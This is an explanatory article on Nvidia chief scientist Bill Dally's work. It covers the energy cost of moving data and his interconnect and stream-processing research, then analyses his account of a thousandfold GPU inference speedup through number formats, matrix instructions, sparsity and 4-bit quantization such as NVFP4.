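# Bill Dally on AI hardware: where the speed gains came from, whether they will last, and what he says about AI risk

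## Dally's career and the cost of moving data

William J. (Bill) Dally, born in 1960, is an American computer scientist and the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia. He took the post in January 2009 and still held it in May 2026, when Informa's *Bill Dally*, a speaker page for a conference in Singapore, listed him as chief scientist. Before Nvidia he spent twelve years at Stanford University, where he chaired the computer science department. He also runs Nvidia Research, which has more than 300 researchers according to Applied Materials' *Bill Dally*, an undated biography.

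Nvidia's best-known product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and GPUs are now the main chips for AI training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from data, and inference runs the trained model to get an answer. Both consist mostly of multiplications and additions, so manufacturers state a chip's peak speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) and its efficiency in TOPS per watt.

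People who write about AI hardware cite Dally chiefly for his account of how a single GPU became about a thousand times faster at inference in ten years. He attributes only a minor part of the gain to the process, the term for a manufacturing generation, which engineers name in nanometres, with smaller numbers meaning smaller transistors. He attributes much more to number formats and complex instructions. Number formats are the ways a chip can store a number in bits, such as 32-bit floating point (FP32) or 8-bit integer (Int8). Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits is called quantization, and it introduces rounding error. Complex instructions are single commands that each do many multiplications and additions, which spreads the overhead of issuing the command over many operations. Sparsity, the presence of zeros that the hardware can skip, adds a further factor. Moore's law, the usual explanation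 for faster chips, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. GPU speed on AI has grown faster than Moore's law would give, a trend sometimes called Huang's law after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Dally makes this case as an insider who has the design data and a stake in the product. But his reasoning predates Nvidia's AI business, and most of it rests on the fact that a computer usually uses far more energy to fetch a number than to calculate with it.

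### What it costs to fetch a number

Dally's conference slides, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), list the energy used by some common operations in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. DRAM, in the last row, is a computer's main memory, which sits on separate chips from the processor.

| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 |
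| Read 32 bits from a small (8-kilobyte) on-chip memory | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from DRAM | 640 |

When a chip multiplies two 32-bit floating-point numbers stored in DRAM, reading them uses 1,280 pJ and multiplying them uses 3.7 pJ, so the arithmetic accounts for about 0.3 percent of the total energy. If both numbers are in the small on-chip memory instead, reading them uses 10 pJ. The multiplication still uses 3.7 pJ, but the total falls by a factor of about 94, to 13.7 pJ.

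The main change is distance. Dally (2026) explained this in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture at the National University of Singapore, using a case between the two extremes, a large memory spread over the whole chip. Reading a word from it takes about 50 pJ. Engineers build such a memory from many small banks, and reading the bank itself takes only 5 pJ. The other 45 pJ are used to carry the address to the bank and the data back.

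Mark Horowitz, a Stanford colleague of Dally's, published the table in 2014. It describes a 45 nm process, while Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a 4 nm one, so the 640 pJ figure for a memory access doesn't apply to current chips. Dally uses the table for its proportions, as a rule of thumb that each step further from the arithmetic takes about ten times more energy. The share of a chip's energy that goes on moving data also depends on how well its designers have kept data close to the arithmetic. Dally showed an energy breakdown for one experimental AI chip from Nvidia Research in which arithmetic was the largest single item, at 47 percent, as one would expect of a design that already keeps most of its data close by.

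### Messages between computers

At Bell Labs, from 1980 to 1982, Dally contributed to the BELLMAC-32 microprocessor. *Dr. Bill Dally* (2023), a biography from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, also credits him with designing the MARS accelerator there, a machine for simulating logic circuits. As a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), he designed another simulator, MOSSIM, and then the Torus Routing Chip, which established his reputation.

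The chip addressed a problem of parallel computers in the 1980s. These machines consisted of many small computers, or nodes, and a message to a distant node had to pass through the nodes between. In the older method, store-and-forward, each node received the whole message before sending it on. A speaker at Hot Chips, an annual conference of chip designers, set out the arithmetic. If a message has length *L*, each channel carries *B* bits per second and the route has *D* channels, store-and-forward takes *D* × (*L*/*B*). If each node instead passes on the front of the message as soon as it has read the address, the time is *T* × *D* + *L*/*B*, where *T* is the short delay at each step. This is faster because the full transmission time, *L*/*B*, counts once instead of at every node.

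Dally's prototype carried 64 million bits per second in each dimension and added 150 nanoseconds per step. At those speeds a 1,024-bit message over ten channels takes 160 microseconds by store-and-forward and 17.5 by the newer method. Distance had almost stopped mattering, at least for time. (Energy was not yet the concern.)

When the next channel is busy, a node can store the whole message, but this requires a lot of memory at every node. In wormhole routing, the message instead waits where it is, stretched across several channels. This needs less memory, but it can lock up the machine if message A waits for a channel that B occupies, B waits for C, and C waits for A. Dally and Seitz (1986), in *Deadlock Free Message Routing in Multiprocessor Interconnection Networks*, showed that a routing scheme is free of such deadlocks exactly when the graph of which channel can wait for which contains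 no cycle. They also showed how to remove the cycles by dividing each physical channel into several virtual channels, which are separate queues that share one set of wires. In a ring of nodes, for example, messages can switch from one queue to the other at a fixed point, which keeps the chain of waiting from forming a loop.

DARPA credits the Torus Routing Chip with pioneering wormhole routing. The speaker at Hot Chips gave a slightly different history, crediting work by Charles Seitz, Dally's doctoral supervisor, in 1984 and by Seitz and Dally together in 1986. Large commercial machines such as the Intel Paragon and the Cray T3D used the technique in the 1990s. Fast networks matter again in today's AI clusters, where thousands of GPUs work on one model.

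Dally was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1986 to 1997, according to the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering's *Dr Bill Dally*. His group there built two experimental parallel computers, the J-Machine and the M-Machine. Their hardware provided very fast basic operations for sending messages and synchronizing processors, while the software determined the programming style. Stephen Keckler, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Dally at MIT, joined Nvidia in the same year as Dally and now heads its architecture research.

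### Stream processing

At Stanford in the late 1990s, Dally turned to what engineers called the memory wall, the gap between how fast processors can compute and how fast memory can supply them with data. At a London panel in November 2025, he recalled realising that a program organised into "kernels connected by streams" could do a great deal of arithmetic with very little memory access (transcript, The Singju Post, 2025).

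Dally and his group were trying to reduce the waste in conventional chips. *Programmable Stream Processors* (Kapasi, Rixner, Dally and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of Intel's Itanium 2, in which the arithmetic units and their registers took up only 6.5 percent of the chip's area. Communication, control and storage filled the rest.

A stream is a sequence of data items of the same type, and a kernel is a small program that applies the same calculation to every item. A kernel can access only its input and output streams, not arbitrary locations in memory. This restriction allows the compiler to determine in advance where every number will go and to divide the data among three levels of storage. Temporary values inside a kernel stay in local registers beside the arithmetic units. Results that pass from one kernel to the next go through a larger on-chip store, the stream register file.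 Only data that must outlast the whole calculation goes to DRAM.

*Merrimac* (Dally, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2003) traces a simulated physics problem through such a chip. The processor loads a strip of about a thousand grid cells from DRAM into the stream register file. Four kernels then process the strip in turn, each passing its results to the next through that file. The processor writes the updated strip back to DRAM only after the last kernel, and loads the next strip in the meantime. Each cell needs 300 operations, which make 900 accesses to local registers, move 58 words through the stream register file and exchange just 12 words with the memory system. An ordinary cache might handle some of the same traffic, but each access to it has to cross long wires and check whether the data is there.

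The saving depends on wire length. In the paper's figures for a 130 nm process, a 64-bit floating-point operation used about 50 pJ. Moving its three operands across the chip used about 1,000 pJ, twenty times as much, while moving them over short local wires used 10 pJ.

In simulation, Merrimac, a design for a scientific supercomputer, reached between 18 and 52 percent of peak speed on three scientific applications, with under 1.5 percent of data references leaving the chip. The group's earlier media processor, Imagine, was built as a physical chip. Kapasi and colleagues reported that when it encoded video, local registers handled 98.7 percent of all data accesses and DRAM 0.21 percent. They left out one stage of the encoder, Huffman coding, because it runs step by step and suits an ordinary processor better. As that omission suggests, stream processing needs long runs of identical work, which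 are found in video, physics and, it later turned out, neural networks. In his slides *Stream Processor Architecture* (2003), Dally also conceded that for scientific work "global memory bandwidth is still an issue".

DARPA says that Merrimac "led to GPU computing", the use of graphics chips for general calculation, and Dally made the same connection between stream processing and GPUs in London. The influence probably ran in both directions. In 2003 Kapasi and colleagues were already citing an Nvidia graphics chip, the GeForce4, as an example of efficient communication between hundreds of arithmetic units, though it lacked flexibility. John Owens, a co-author and one of Dally's doctoral students, had just written his thesis on running computer graphics on a stream processor, and he later made his career in GPU computing at the University of California, Davis.

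### Twenty picojoules per operation

In 2007 DARPA asked what technology it would take to build, by 2015, a computer that does 10<sup>18</sup> floating-point operations per second (an exaflop), as the leader of the resulting study recalled in IEEE Spectrum (2011). Dally was Stanford's member of the study group, according to Kogge (2009), whose slides give the target as one exaflop within 20 megawatts and 500 racks.

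Dividing the power by the speed gives 20 pJ for each operation, which has to cover everything, including memory and network. By the 45 nm table above, a single read from DRAM would take 32 times that much energy. In September 2008 the group reported that current technology trends were "insufficient" to reach the goal in five to ten years, according to Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale*. Dally (2009), by then at Nvidia, presented the findings the next year and put power first among four challenges. Extrapolating from existing designs gave more than 100 megawatts, over five times the target.

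*GPUs and the Future of Parallel Computing* (Keckler, Dally and colleagues, 2011) also uses the 20 pJ figure. The article discusses the obstacles to building machines of that size with the GPUs of the day. *Homework Slides* (VanOrden, 2013), a summary for a University of Washington class, gives the article's main numbers. A conventional processor (CPU) used about 1,700 pJ per operation and a GPU about 225, so to reach 20 pJ the CPU had to improve 85-fold and the GPU elevenfold. Smaller transistors would provide only about a fourfold improvement. The rest, about twentyfold for the CPU and nearly threefold for the GPU, had to come from architecture.

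That factor of four reflects much lower expectations than in 2003, when Dally and colleagues still assumed that the energy of an operation shrinks with the cube of transistor size, which meant eight times as much arithmetic for the same power every five years. The energy a transistor needs to switch depends on its capacitance and the square of the supply voltage, so the cube law holds only if the voltage falls along with the size. By 2011 the voltage had nearly stopped falling, and the energy per operation was shrinking roughly in line with size alone. Dally and his co-authors argued that better chips would have to come more from better design than from manufacturing. They were writing about supercomputers, before Dally became interested in AI hardware as a product.

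### A breakfast in 2010

Dally said in London that he came to AI through a breakfast in 2010 with Andrew Ng, a Stanford colleague who was then working at Google "finding cats on the internet" with a neural network and 16,000 CPUs. Ng persuaded him that the technology was important. Dally and Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia repeated the experiment on 48 GPUs, in 2011 as he remembered it. The result convinced Dally that Nvidia should design its GPUs for deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

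That is one GPU for every 333 CPUs. The ratio compares processor counts, not speeds, because Dally did not say how long either run took, and he was recalling events from about fifteen years earlier. The breakfast was also not Nvidia's only introduction to the field. On the same panel, according to The Singju Post's transcript, Huang recalled that researchers from Toronto, New York University and Stanford had all approached the company around that time. Dally told his Singapore audience that the GPU project, which he began at Nvidia Research in late 2010, became cuDNN, Nvidia's software library for running neural networks on its GPUs.

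The London panel brought together winners of the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, which went to seven people for contributions to modern machine learning. Dally and Huang received it for the GPU architectures behind today's AI systems, according to NVIDIA (2025).

Dally's best-known student in AI is Song Han, who worked with him at Stanford on making neural networks smaller. In 2015 they and their co-authors showed that most of the connections in a trained network can be removed without losing accuracy, and a year later they published the design of a chip, EIE, that runs such compressed networks directly. Removing connections leaves fewer numbers to fetch, but the remaining numbers are scattered irregularly, which parallel hardware handles badly. Dally has said he spent the next four or five years looking for a way around that problem.

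## How one GPU became a thousand times faster in ten years

The solution Nvidia eventually adopted doubled the peak speed of its chips. In his Hot Chips keynote on 29 August 2023, Dally charted the peak inference speeds of seven Nvidia GPUs and attributed the gains to four factors, of which this doubling was the smallest. The release years below come from the hardware database of Epoch AI, a research group.

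| GPU | Year | Peak TOPS | Gain over previous chip | New feature on Dally's chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X | 2012 | 3.94 | | 32-bit arithmetic |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.84 | 1.7 | |
| P100 | 2016 | 21.2 | 3.1 | 16-bit numbers, dot products |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 5.9 | Matrix instructions |
| Q8000 | 2018 | 261 | 2.1 | 8-bit matrix instructions |
| A100 | 2020 | 1,248 | 4.8 | Structured sparsity |
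| H100 | 2022 | 4,000 | 3.2 | 8-bit floating point |

The H100 is 1,015 times as fast as the K20X. Dally attributes a factor of about 16 to number formats, 12.5 to complex instructions, 2.5 to the manufacturing process and 2 to sparsity, which multiply to 1,000.

Dally updated the chart on 13 November 2024 for a US National Academies workshop on the electricity use of AI data centres. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) added the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at 20,000 TOPS, and raised the total to 5,000 times in twelve years. The factor for number formats is now 32 and the factor for process is 3, while those for instructions and sparsity are unchanged. Die size adds a new factor of 2, because the B200 joins two dies (pieces of silicon), each as large as manufacturers can make, into one GPU. Multiplied together, the factors give 4,800. He repeated the 5,000 figure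 in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*.

Both versions, 1,000 times in ten years and 5,000 times in twelve, mean that speed about doubled each year. But the recent gains have different sources from the earlier ones. By Dally's own factors, the B200 improved on the H100 by 2 times from halving the bits, 2 times from doubling the silicon and 1.2 times from a better manufacturing process, with nothing new from instructions or sparsity. The chart's axis is still labeled "Int 8 TOPS", although the B200's 20,000 is its speed with 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the B200 is rated at 10,000, or 5,000 per die, compared with 4,000 for the H100.

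### Fewer bits

A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, 8 for an exponent, which sets the range, and 23 for a fraction, which sets the precision. Machine-learning researchers found that many of a network's calculations could use much less precise numbers without making its answers less accurate. Climateer Investing's *Nvidia's Chief Scientist Bill Dally Explains The 4 Ingredients* (2023), which reprints part of an IEEE Spectrum report on the keynote, quotes Dally's rule that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32 bits to 8, a quarter as many, therefore cuts the energy to a sixteenth, which is presumably where his factor of 16 comes from.

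The circuits also shrink. According to Dally's slides, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier on a 45 nm chip takes up 7,700 square micrometres and an 8-bit integer multiplier takes up 282, so 27 of the smaller multipliers fit in the space of one larger one.

By the square rule, going from 8 bits to 4 should give another factor of four. Dally counts only a factor of two, in line with the B200's rated speeds. One likely reason is that the resources needed to store and move a number grow in proportion to its bit count, not to the square of that count.

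Designers can also choose how to divide a number's bits between range and precision. Google's bfloat16 format keeps all 8 exponent bits of FP32 but has fewer fraction bits, so it covers the same range with less precision. The H100 has two 8-bit floating-point formats, one with slightly more precision and the other with slightly more range.

### One instruction, many multiplications

Before a chip can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at 30 pJ per instruction on a 45 nm chip, whatever the instruction does. The biggest instruction on the K20X was a fused multiply-add, which does one multiplication and one addition. Later chips can use a single instruction to compute a dot product of four pairs of numbers or multiply two small matrices.

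| Instruction | What it does | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead ÷ arithmetic | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 | 2,000% | 95% |
| HDP4A | Four-element dot product | 6 | 500% | 83% |
| HMMA | 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 27% | 21% |
| IMMA | 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 | 19% | 16% |

The single overhead column on Dally's slide lists 2000%, 500%, 22% and 16%, but it seems to mix two measures. The figures for HFMA and HDP4A are overhead divided by arithmetic, while those for the matrix instructions are close to overhead's share of the total. Mixing the measures makes the improvement look a little larger than it is, though it is large on either one.

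Nvidia calls the units that carry out matrix instructions tensor cores. According to The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia's "Hopper" GPU Architecture*, those in the V100 multiply 4×4 matrices, and each product takes 64 multiply-adds. If Dally's 110 pJ is the energy of one product, each multiply-add uses about 2.2 pJ, including its share of the overhead. A separate HFMA uses 31.5 pJ, about 14 times as much. That is close to Dally's factor of 12.5, though he doesn't show how he calculated it.

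"You want complex instructions to do a lot of work," Dally said in a talk quoted in The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. Much of computer architecture since the 1980s has followed the opposite advice, to keep instructions simple. Dally also applies his reasoning to companies that sell specialised AI chips. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia blog post by Merritt, reports his view that complex instructions make GPUs as efficient as dedicated accelerators and leave them fully programmable. On the figures above, a rival chip with no instructions at all would save at most about a fifth of the energy of a matrix multiplication. A conventional processor wastes far more. Dally's example is an ARM core that uses 250 pJ for a 16-bit addition, of which the addition itself needs 0.032 pJ.

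### Skipping zeros

*Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), by Song Han, Dally and colleagues, describes a way of removing connections from a neural network, known as pruning. They deleted the connections whose weights were close to zero and retrained the rest to compensate. This removed about 89% of the weights in AlexNet, an image classifier, and about 92% of those in the larger VGG-16.

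*Deep Compression*, by Han, Mao and Dally, added two steps. The first grouped the surviving weights into clusters, so that the network could store a short index into a table of shared values instead of each weight. The second applied Huffman coding, which gives the most frequent symbols the shortest codes. AlexNet shrank from 240 megabytes to 6.9, a factor of 35, and VGG-16 from 552 to 11.3, a factor of 49, still without loss of accuracy. These were image networks of the early 2010s, and the ratios don't carry over to language models.

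A network that small fits in on-chip memory, so the EIE chip design (2016) stored it there instead of in DRAM. Its designers attributed a 120-fold energy saving to that change alone, about what one would expect from the table of memory energy use. EIE also skipped multiplications in which either the weight or the activation (the value passed on from the previous layer) was zero. SCNN (2017), a design from Nvidia and several universities, did the same for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. It ran 2.7 times as fast as a comparable chip that processed every number, and used 2.3 times less energy. These gains were modest given the number of zeros, because the chip has to keep track of where the remaining numbers belong, and some multipliers sit idle while others finish.

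In 2020, the A100 avoided the problem by restricting where the zeros can go. Of every four neighbouring weights, at least two must be zero. The chip stores the other two with a small label for their positions, and uses the label to pick out the matching activations. Every group of four then needs exactly two multiplications, so the multipliers stay in step and finish in half the time. But the chip skips only half of the weights, while pruning had removed about 90 percent, so most of the possible gain is lost.

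The doubling also applies only to models pruned to this pattern. Any other model runs at the "dense" speed, which for the A100 is 624 TOPS instead of 1,248, according to earlier Dally slides hosted by ACM, a computing society. Nvidia still included the doubling in the B200's rated speed in 2024, but independent analysts often leave it out. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), for example, uses dense figures throughout. "We're not done with sparsity," Dally said in the keynote, according to Merritt in *Wide Horizons*, and he named zeros among the activations and a higher share of zeros among the weights as the next targets.

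### How much credit smaller transistors deserve

The thousandfold figure compares 32-bit arithmetic on the K20X with sparse 8-bit arithmetic on the H100. Without sparsity, the gain is about 500-fold. With plain 32-bit arithmetic on both chips, it is about 17-fold, based on Epoch AI's figures of 3.9 trillion operations per second for the K20X and 67 trillion for the H100.

Dally's four factors don't readily explain the 17-fold gain in plain 32-bit arithmetic. Such arithmetic doesn't benefit from small formats, matrix instructions or sparsity, which leaves only process, and he puts process at 2.5. Higher transistor density could explain much of the difference. Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law* gives figures for TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, of 16.6 million transistors per square millimetre at 28 nm and 138.2 million at 5 nm, an eightfold increase. A reader commenting on Tom's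 Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing* likewise objected that 2.5 could be right only for clock speed and leaves out density. Denser transistors also make room for the tensor cores.

Google built its first TPU, an AI chip from 2015, on a 28 nm process, the same generation as the K20X, but gave it 8-bit numbers and one very large matrix unit. Epoch AI lists it at 92 TOPS, which is 23 times the K20X. So formats and matrix hardware could give a factor of 23 without smaller transistors. The H100's dense speed is about 22 times that of the TPU, and Dally's factor for process accounts for only a small part of that increase.

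The H100 does only about 2.3 times as many dense 8-bit operations per watt as the TPU, because it has a power rating of 700 watts and the TPU had one of 75. That is close to Dally's 2.5. The TPU has an advantage in this comparison because it could do little besides inference, so the true figure for process may be somewhat higher. Still, 2.5 looks reasonable as an estimate of how much energy smaller transistors saved per operation, but too low as an estimate of how much speed they made possible. Dally doesn't specify in his slides which he meant. Energy would fit his general outlook, since heat limits how many of a chip's transistors can run at once. Dally (2019) even wrote in *The Future of Computing* that "Process Technology isn't Helping us Anymore".

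Some of the speed came from using more power. Dally's 2024 slides give a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency beside the 5,000-fold gain in speed, so the power per GPU rose about fourfold. The second die can account for a factor of two. The other factor of two must be included in the gains credited to formats, instructions, process and sparsity, because those gains multiply to 2,400, about twice the efficiency gain. Similarly, from the A100 to the H100, peak speed rose 3.2 times, but power rose from 400 to 700 watts, so speed per watt rose only 1.8 times.

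### Independent measurements

Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit performance of AI chips has grown by 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. This comes to about 22 times over ten years, far below Dally's thousand, but the two results are compatible because Epoch's trend holds the number of bits fixed and so excludes most of what Dally counts. Epoch measures the effect of new number formats and tensor cores separately. On average, chips run 8-bit tensor operations about 13 times as fast as plain 32-bit ones. For the H100, Epoch's text gives a ratio of 59, which matches the chip's sparse speed, but the dense speed in its table gives 30. Epoch credits the new formats and tensor cores with about half of the overall gain since their introduction.

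A third approach multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits scores the same. Epoch AI found that, by this measure, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 at 5.5 times the price. Applied to the first and last points on Dally's 2023 chart, without sparsity, the measure reduces the thousandfold gain to about 127-fold. This probably understates the gain, because people who run a neural network want its answers, and if 8 bits give the same answers as 32, the extra 24 are of no use to them.

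Dally's 1,250-fold efficiency gain in twelve years works out to 81 percent a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found about half that rate. Progress for buyers has also been slower than the chart suggests. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows performance per dollar growing by 49 percent a year since 2023.

All of these figures use peak speed, which chips rarely reach. Epoch AI put actual speed in training at 20 to 70 percent of the peak. Memory is a common reason, since its bandwidth (the rate at which it delivers data) had doubled only about every four years. Between the H100 and the B200, Dally's slides show peak speed rising fivefold and bandwidth only 2.4-fold, from 3.4 to 8 terabytes per second. Smaller number formats make up for most of that gap. A 4-bit number takes half the space of an 8-bit one,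 so the B200's memory delivers 4.7 times as many numbers per second as the H100's.

Dally's keynote also included measured results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times the training of standard models. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first tests two and a half years earlier. Since then, better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. If both maximums come from the same model, the new chip contributed a factor of about 2.7, somewhat less than the 3.2 on the chart. Dally's thousandfold figure leaves out the software gains.

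More recent evidence suggests that peak speed can also understate progress. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These totals cover all chips sold, so they can't confirm Dally's figure for a single GPU, but they show that hardware makers are improving more than just arithmetic speed.

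### Huang's law

At an Nvidia conference in 2018, Jensen Huang spoke of "a new law" because GPUs had sped up simulations of molecules 25-fold in five years. He said Moore's law would have given tenfold, but a doubling every two years gives less than sixfold. The journalist Tekla Perry named it Huang's law that April, in an IEEE Spectrum article listed on Slashdot as *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law*. Christopher Mims made the name popular with a Wall Street Journal column in 2020. His evidence was an earlier version of Dally's chart, which ended with the A100 and a gain of 317 times.

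Mims defined the law as AI chips more than doubling in performance every two years, which is barely stronger than Moore's law. The data he got from Dally showed them more than doubling every year. Doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain over a decade, compared with about 1,000-fold for doubling every year.

Joel Hruska of ExtremeTech replied that there was no such law. According to The Chip Letter's summary, he argued that the gains could not have happened without Moore's law, that eight years of data were too few, and that chip makers were taking the easy gains. The Chip Letter answers that the gains depend only partly on Moore's law and that the trend has since continued. The TPU comparison supports the first answer, but it also suggests that Moore's law contributed more than Dally's factor of 2.5. The Chip Letter largely agrees with Hruska about the easy gains, and it proposes a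 weaker law in which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law but at a declining rate.

Dally expects the trend to last. Merritt reports that Dally sees room for simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better memory and communication circuits. Number formats, the largest factor in Dally's account of the gains, have the most obvious limit. Nvidia went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and two more would leave one bit per number.

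## Smaller numbers, larger clusters and the demand for power

A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so at this size a network's accuracy depends heavily on which sixteen the chip can represent. Dally and his colleagues at Nvidia have worked on that choice for years, and much of what he expects from future chips depends on it.

### One scale for every sixteen numbers

To store weights as small integers, engineers divide each weight by a scale factor and round the result. They usually set the scale factor to the largest absolute value among the weights divided by the largest available integer, which is 7 for signed 4-bit numbers. In this example, eight weights either share one scale or are split into two groups of four, each with its own scale.

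| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.1, −0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.2, −0.4, 0.3, 7.0 |
| After rounding, one shared scale (1.0) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 7 |
| After rounding, separate scales (0.1 and 1.0) | 0.1, −0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0, 0, 0, 7 |

With a shared scale, the large weight turns six of the other seven into zeros. With separate scales, the first group stays intact and only the large weight's three neighbours are affected.

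*VS-Quant* (Dai, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2021), a paper that Dally co-wrote, tested this on real networks with a scale for every 16 to 64 numbers. ResNet50, an image classifier, is right 76.2 percent of the time at full precision. With 4-bit weights and activations, and no retraining, it scored 75.3 percent with the finer scales and 70.8 percent with the best of the conventional ones. At 3 bits the scores were 69.8 and 8.0 percent. In hardware, the 4-bit version used 37 percent less area and 24 percent less energy than an 8-bit design. By Dally's square rule, the multiplications should have used 75 percent less energy, so much of the energy must have gone to something other than multiplication.

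Each extra scale takes up memory. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, his May 2026 lecture in Singapore, Dally said that cutting a layer in half and giving each half its own scale improves the fit and adds almost no overhead, so designers should keep cutting until the next scale adds too much overhead. Nvidia stopped at 16 numbers per scale. An 8-bit scale shared among 16 numbers adds half a bit to each, so a "4-bit" number takes up 4.5 bits.

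### Clipping the largest values

The scale doesn't have to cover the largest value. In Dally's example, the weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, but most are near zero. If the chip treats everything beyond ±0.2 as ±0.2, it stores the few outliers inaccurately, but it can place all sixteen values where most of the weights are.

Sakr, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Clipping and Magnitude-aware Differentiation for Improved Quantization-aware Training*, again with Dally as a co-author, worked out where to cut. For *B*-bit numbers and a cut-off *s*, the mean squared error is approximately

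*J*(*s*) = *P* × *s*² × 4<sup>−*B*</sup>/3 + *C*

where *P* is the share of numbers inside the cut-off and *C* is the error from clipping the rest. The first term is rounding error. Halving *s* divides it by about four, and so does adding one bit. Going from 0.8 to 0.2 is two halvings, so it reduces rounding error about as much as two extra bits would, and the clipping error takes back part of the gain. This agrees with Dally's estimate that clipping is worth "almost two bits".

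The best cut-off is where tightening the range slightly would add as much clipping error as it removes in rounding error. Engineers can find it in advance for weights, but activations change with every input. Sakr and colleagues therefore derived a formula that improves a first guess step by step, and ten steps were enough in their experiments. Using it during training, they reduced several image networks to 4 bits with less than 1 percent loss of accuracy.

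### Logarithmic numbers

Dally has also proposed spacing the values logarithmically. A logarithmic number consists of a sign and an exponent, which can be a fraction. Dally's 2023 slides compare unsigned 4-bit formats by their worst rounding error. For integers, the worst case is 1.5, which has to be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of 33 percent. In a logarithmic format with two fractional exponent bits, each value is 2<sup>1/4</sup> times the one before, or about 19 percent larger, so the error never exceeds about 9 percent. Integers are more accurate for large values, but most of a network's weights are small.

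Logarithmic numbers have a much smaller advantage over floating point, with an error of 9 percent against 13, and Dally says this is why they haven't caught on. The gap is also small in the signed formats that chips use, where the sign leaves three bits of a 4-bit number. Nvidia's 4-bit floating-point format has errors of up to 20 percent over most of its range, while a logarithmic format with one fractional bit would have errors of up to 17 percent.

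Logarithmic numbers are easy to multiply, because the chip only has to add their exponents. Adding the numbers themselves is hard, because the chip must first convert them to ordinary numbers. Dally's solution, described in an Nvidia patent application, is to postpone the conversion. With three fractional bits, the exponent's fractional part has only eight possible values, so the chip sorts the products into eight groups by that value and sums each group using simple shifts. It then converts eight totals instead of, say, 100,000 separate products.

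### From a test chip to NVFP4

Nvidia Research built a 5 nm test chip with per-vector scaling and 4-bit arithmetic. It reached 95.6 TOPS per watt at 0.46 volts on inputs that were half zeros. On his closing slide in 2023, Dally credited the chip with "95.6 TOPS/W on BERT with negligible accuracy loss" (BERT is a language model from 2018). But Keller and colleagues, who designed the chip, report that the 95.6 comes from a single benchmarking layer. On BERT-Base, at the nominal 0.67 volts, they measured 38.7 TOPS per watt and an accuracy loss of 0.7 percent. That is still far above the H100's 5.7 TOPS per watt, calculated from its rated 4,000 TOPS at 700 watts. However, the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers, and a GPU also has to power external memory and network links, which a test chip of 0.153 square millimetres presumably doesn't.

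Per-vector scaling reached the market in NVFP4, the 4-bit format of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Each number has a sign, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, which allows magnitudes of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit floating-point scale, and a 32-bit scale covers the whole tensor (the full array of numbers). Nvidia's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* reports that DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model, lost 1 percent or less in accuracy on key language tasks when engineers converted it from 8 bits to NVFP4.

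Dally says optimum clipping also makes NVFP4 work, but the evidence for this is weaker. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a scale that typically maps the largest number in each block to the largest 4-bit value, which involves no clipping. The 2021 results on ResNet50 didn't use clipping either. An engineer can choose a clipped scale in this format, but a block of only 16 numbers has fewer outliers to clip, so combining clipping and small blocks probably gives less than the sum of their separate gains.

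Training at 4 bits is harder than inference. Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly at 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). It scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent for an 8-bit version. On code it was nearly three points behind, which the researchers suspect is noise. Training failed when every linear layer used 4 bits, so they kept about 16 percent of those layers at 16 bits, though their tests suggest that fewer would have been enough. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that 4-bit training gave a loss about 0.9 percent higher than 16-bit training, and that a refined method cut the difference to 0.6 percent.

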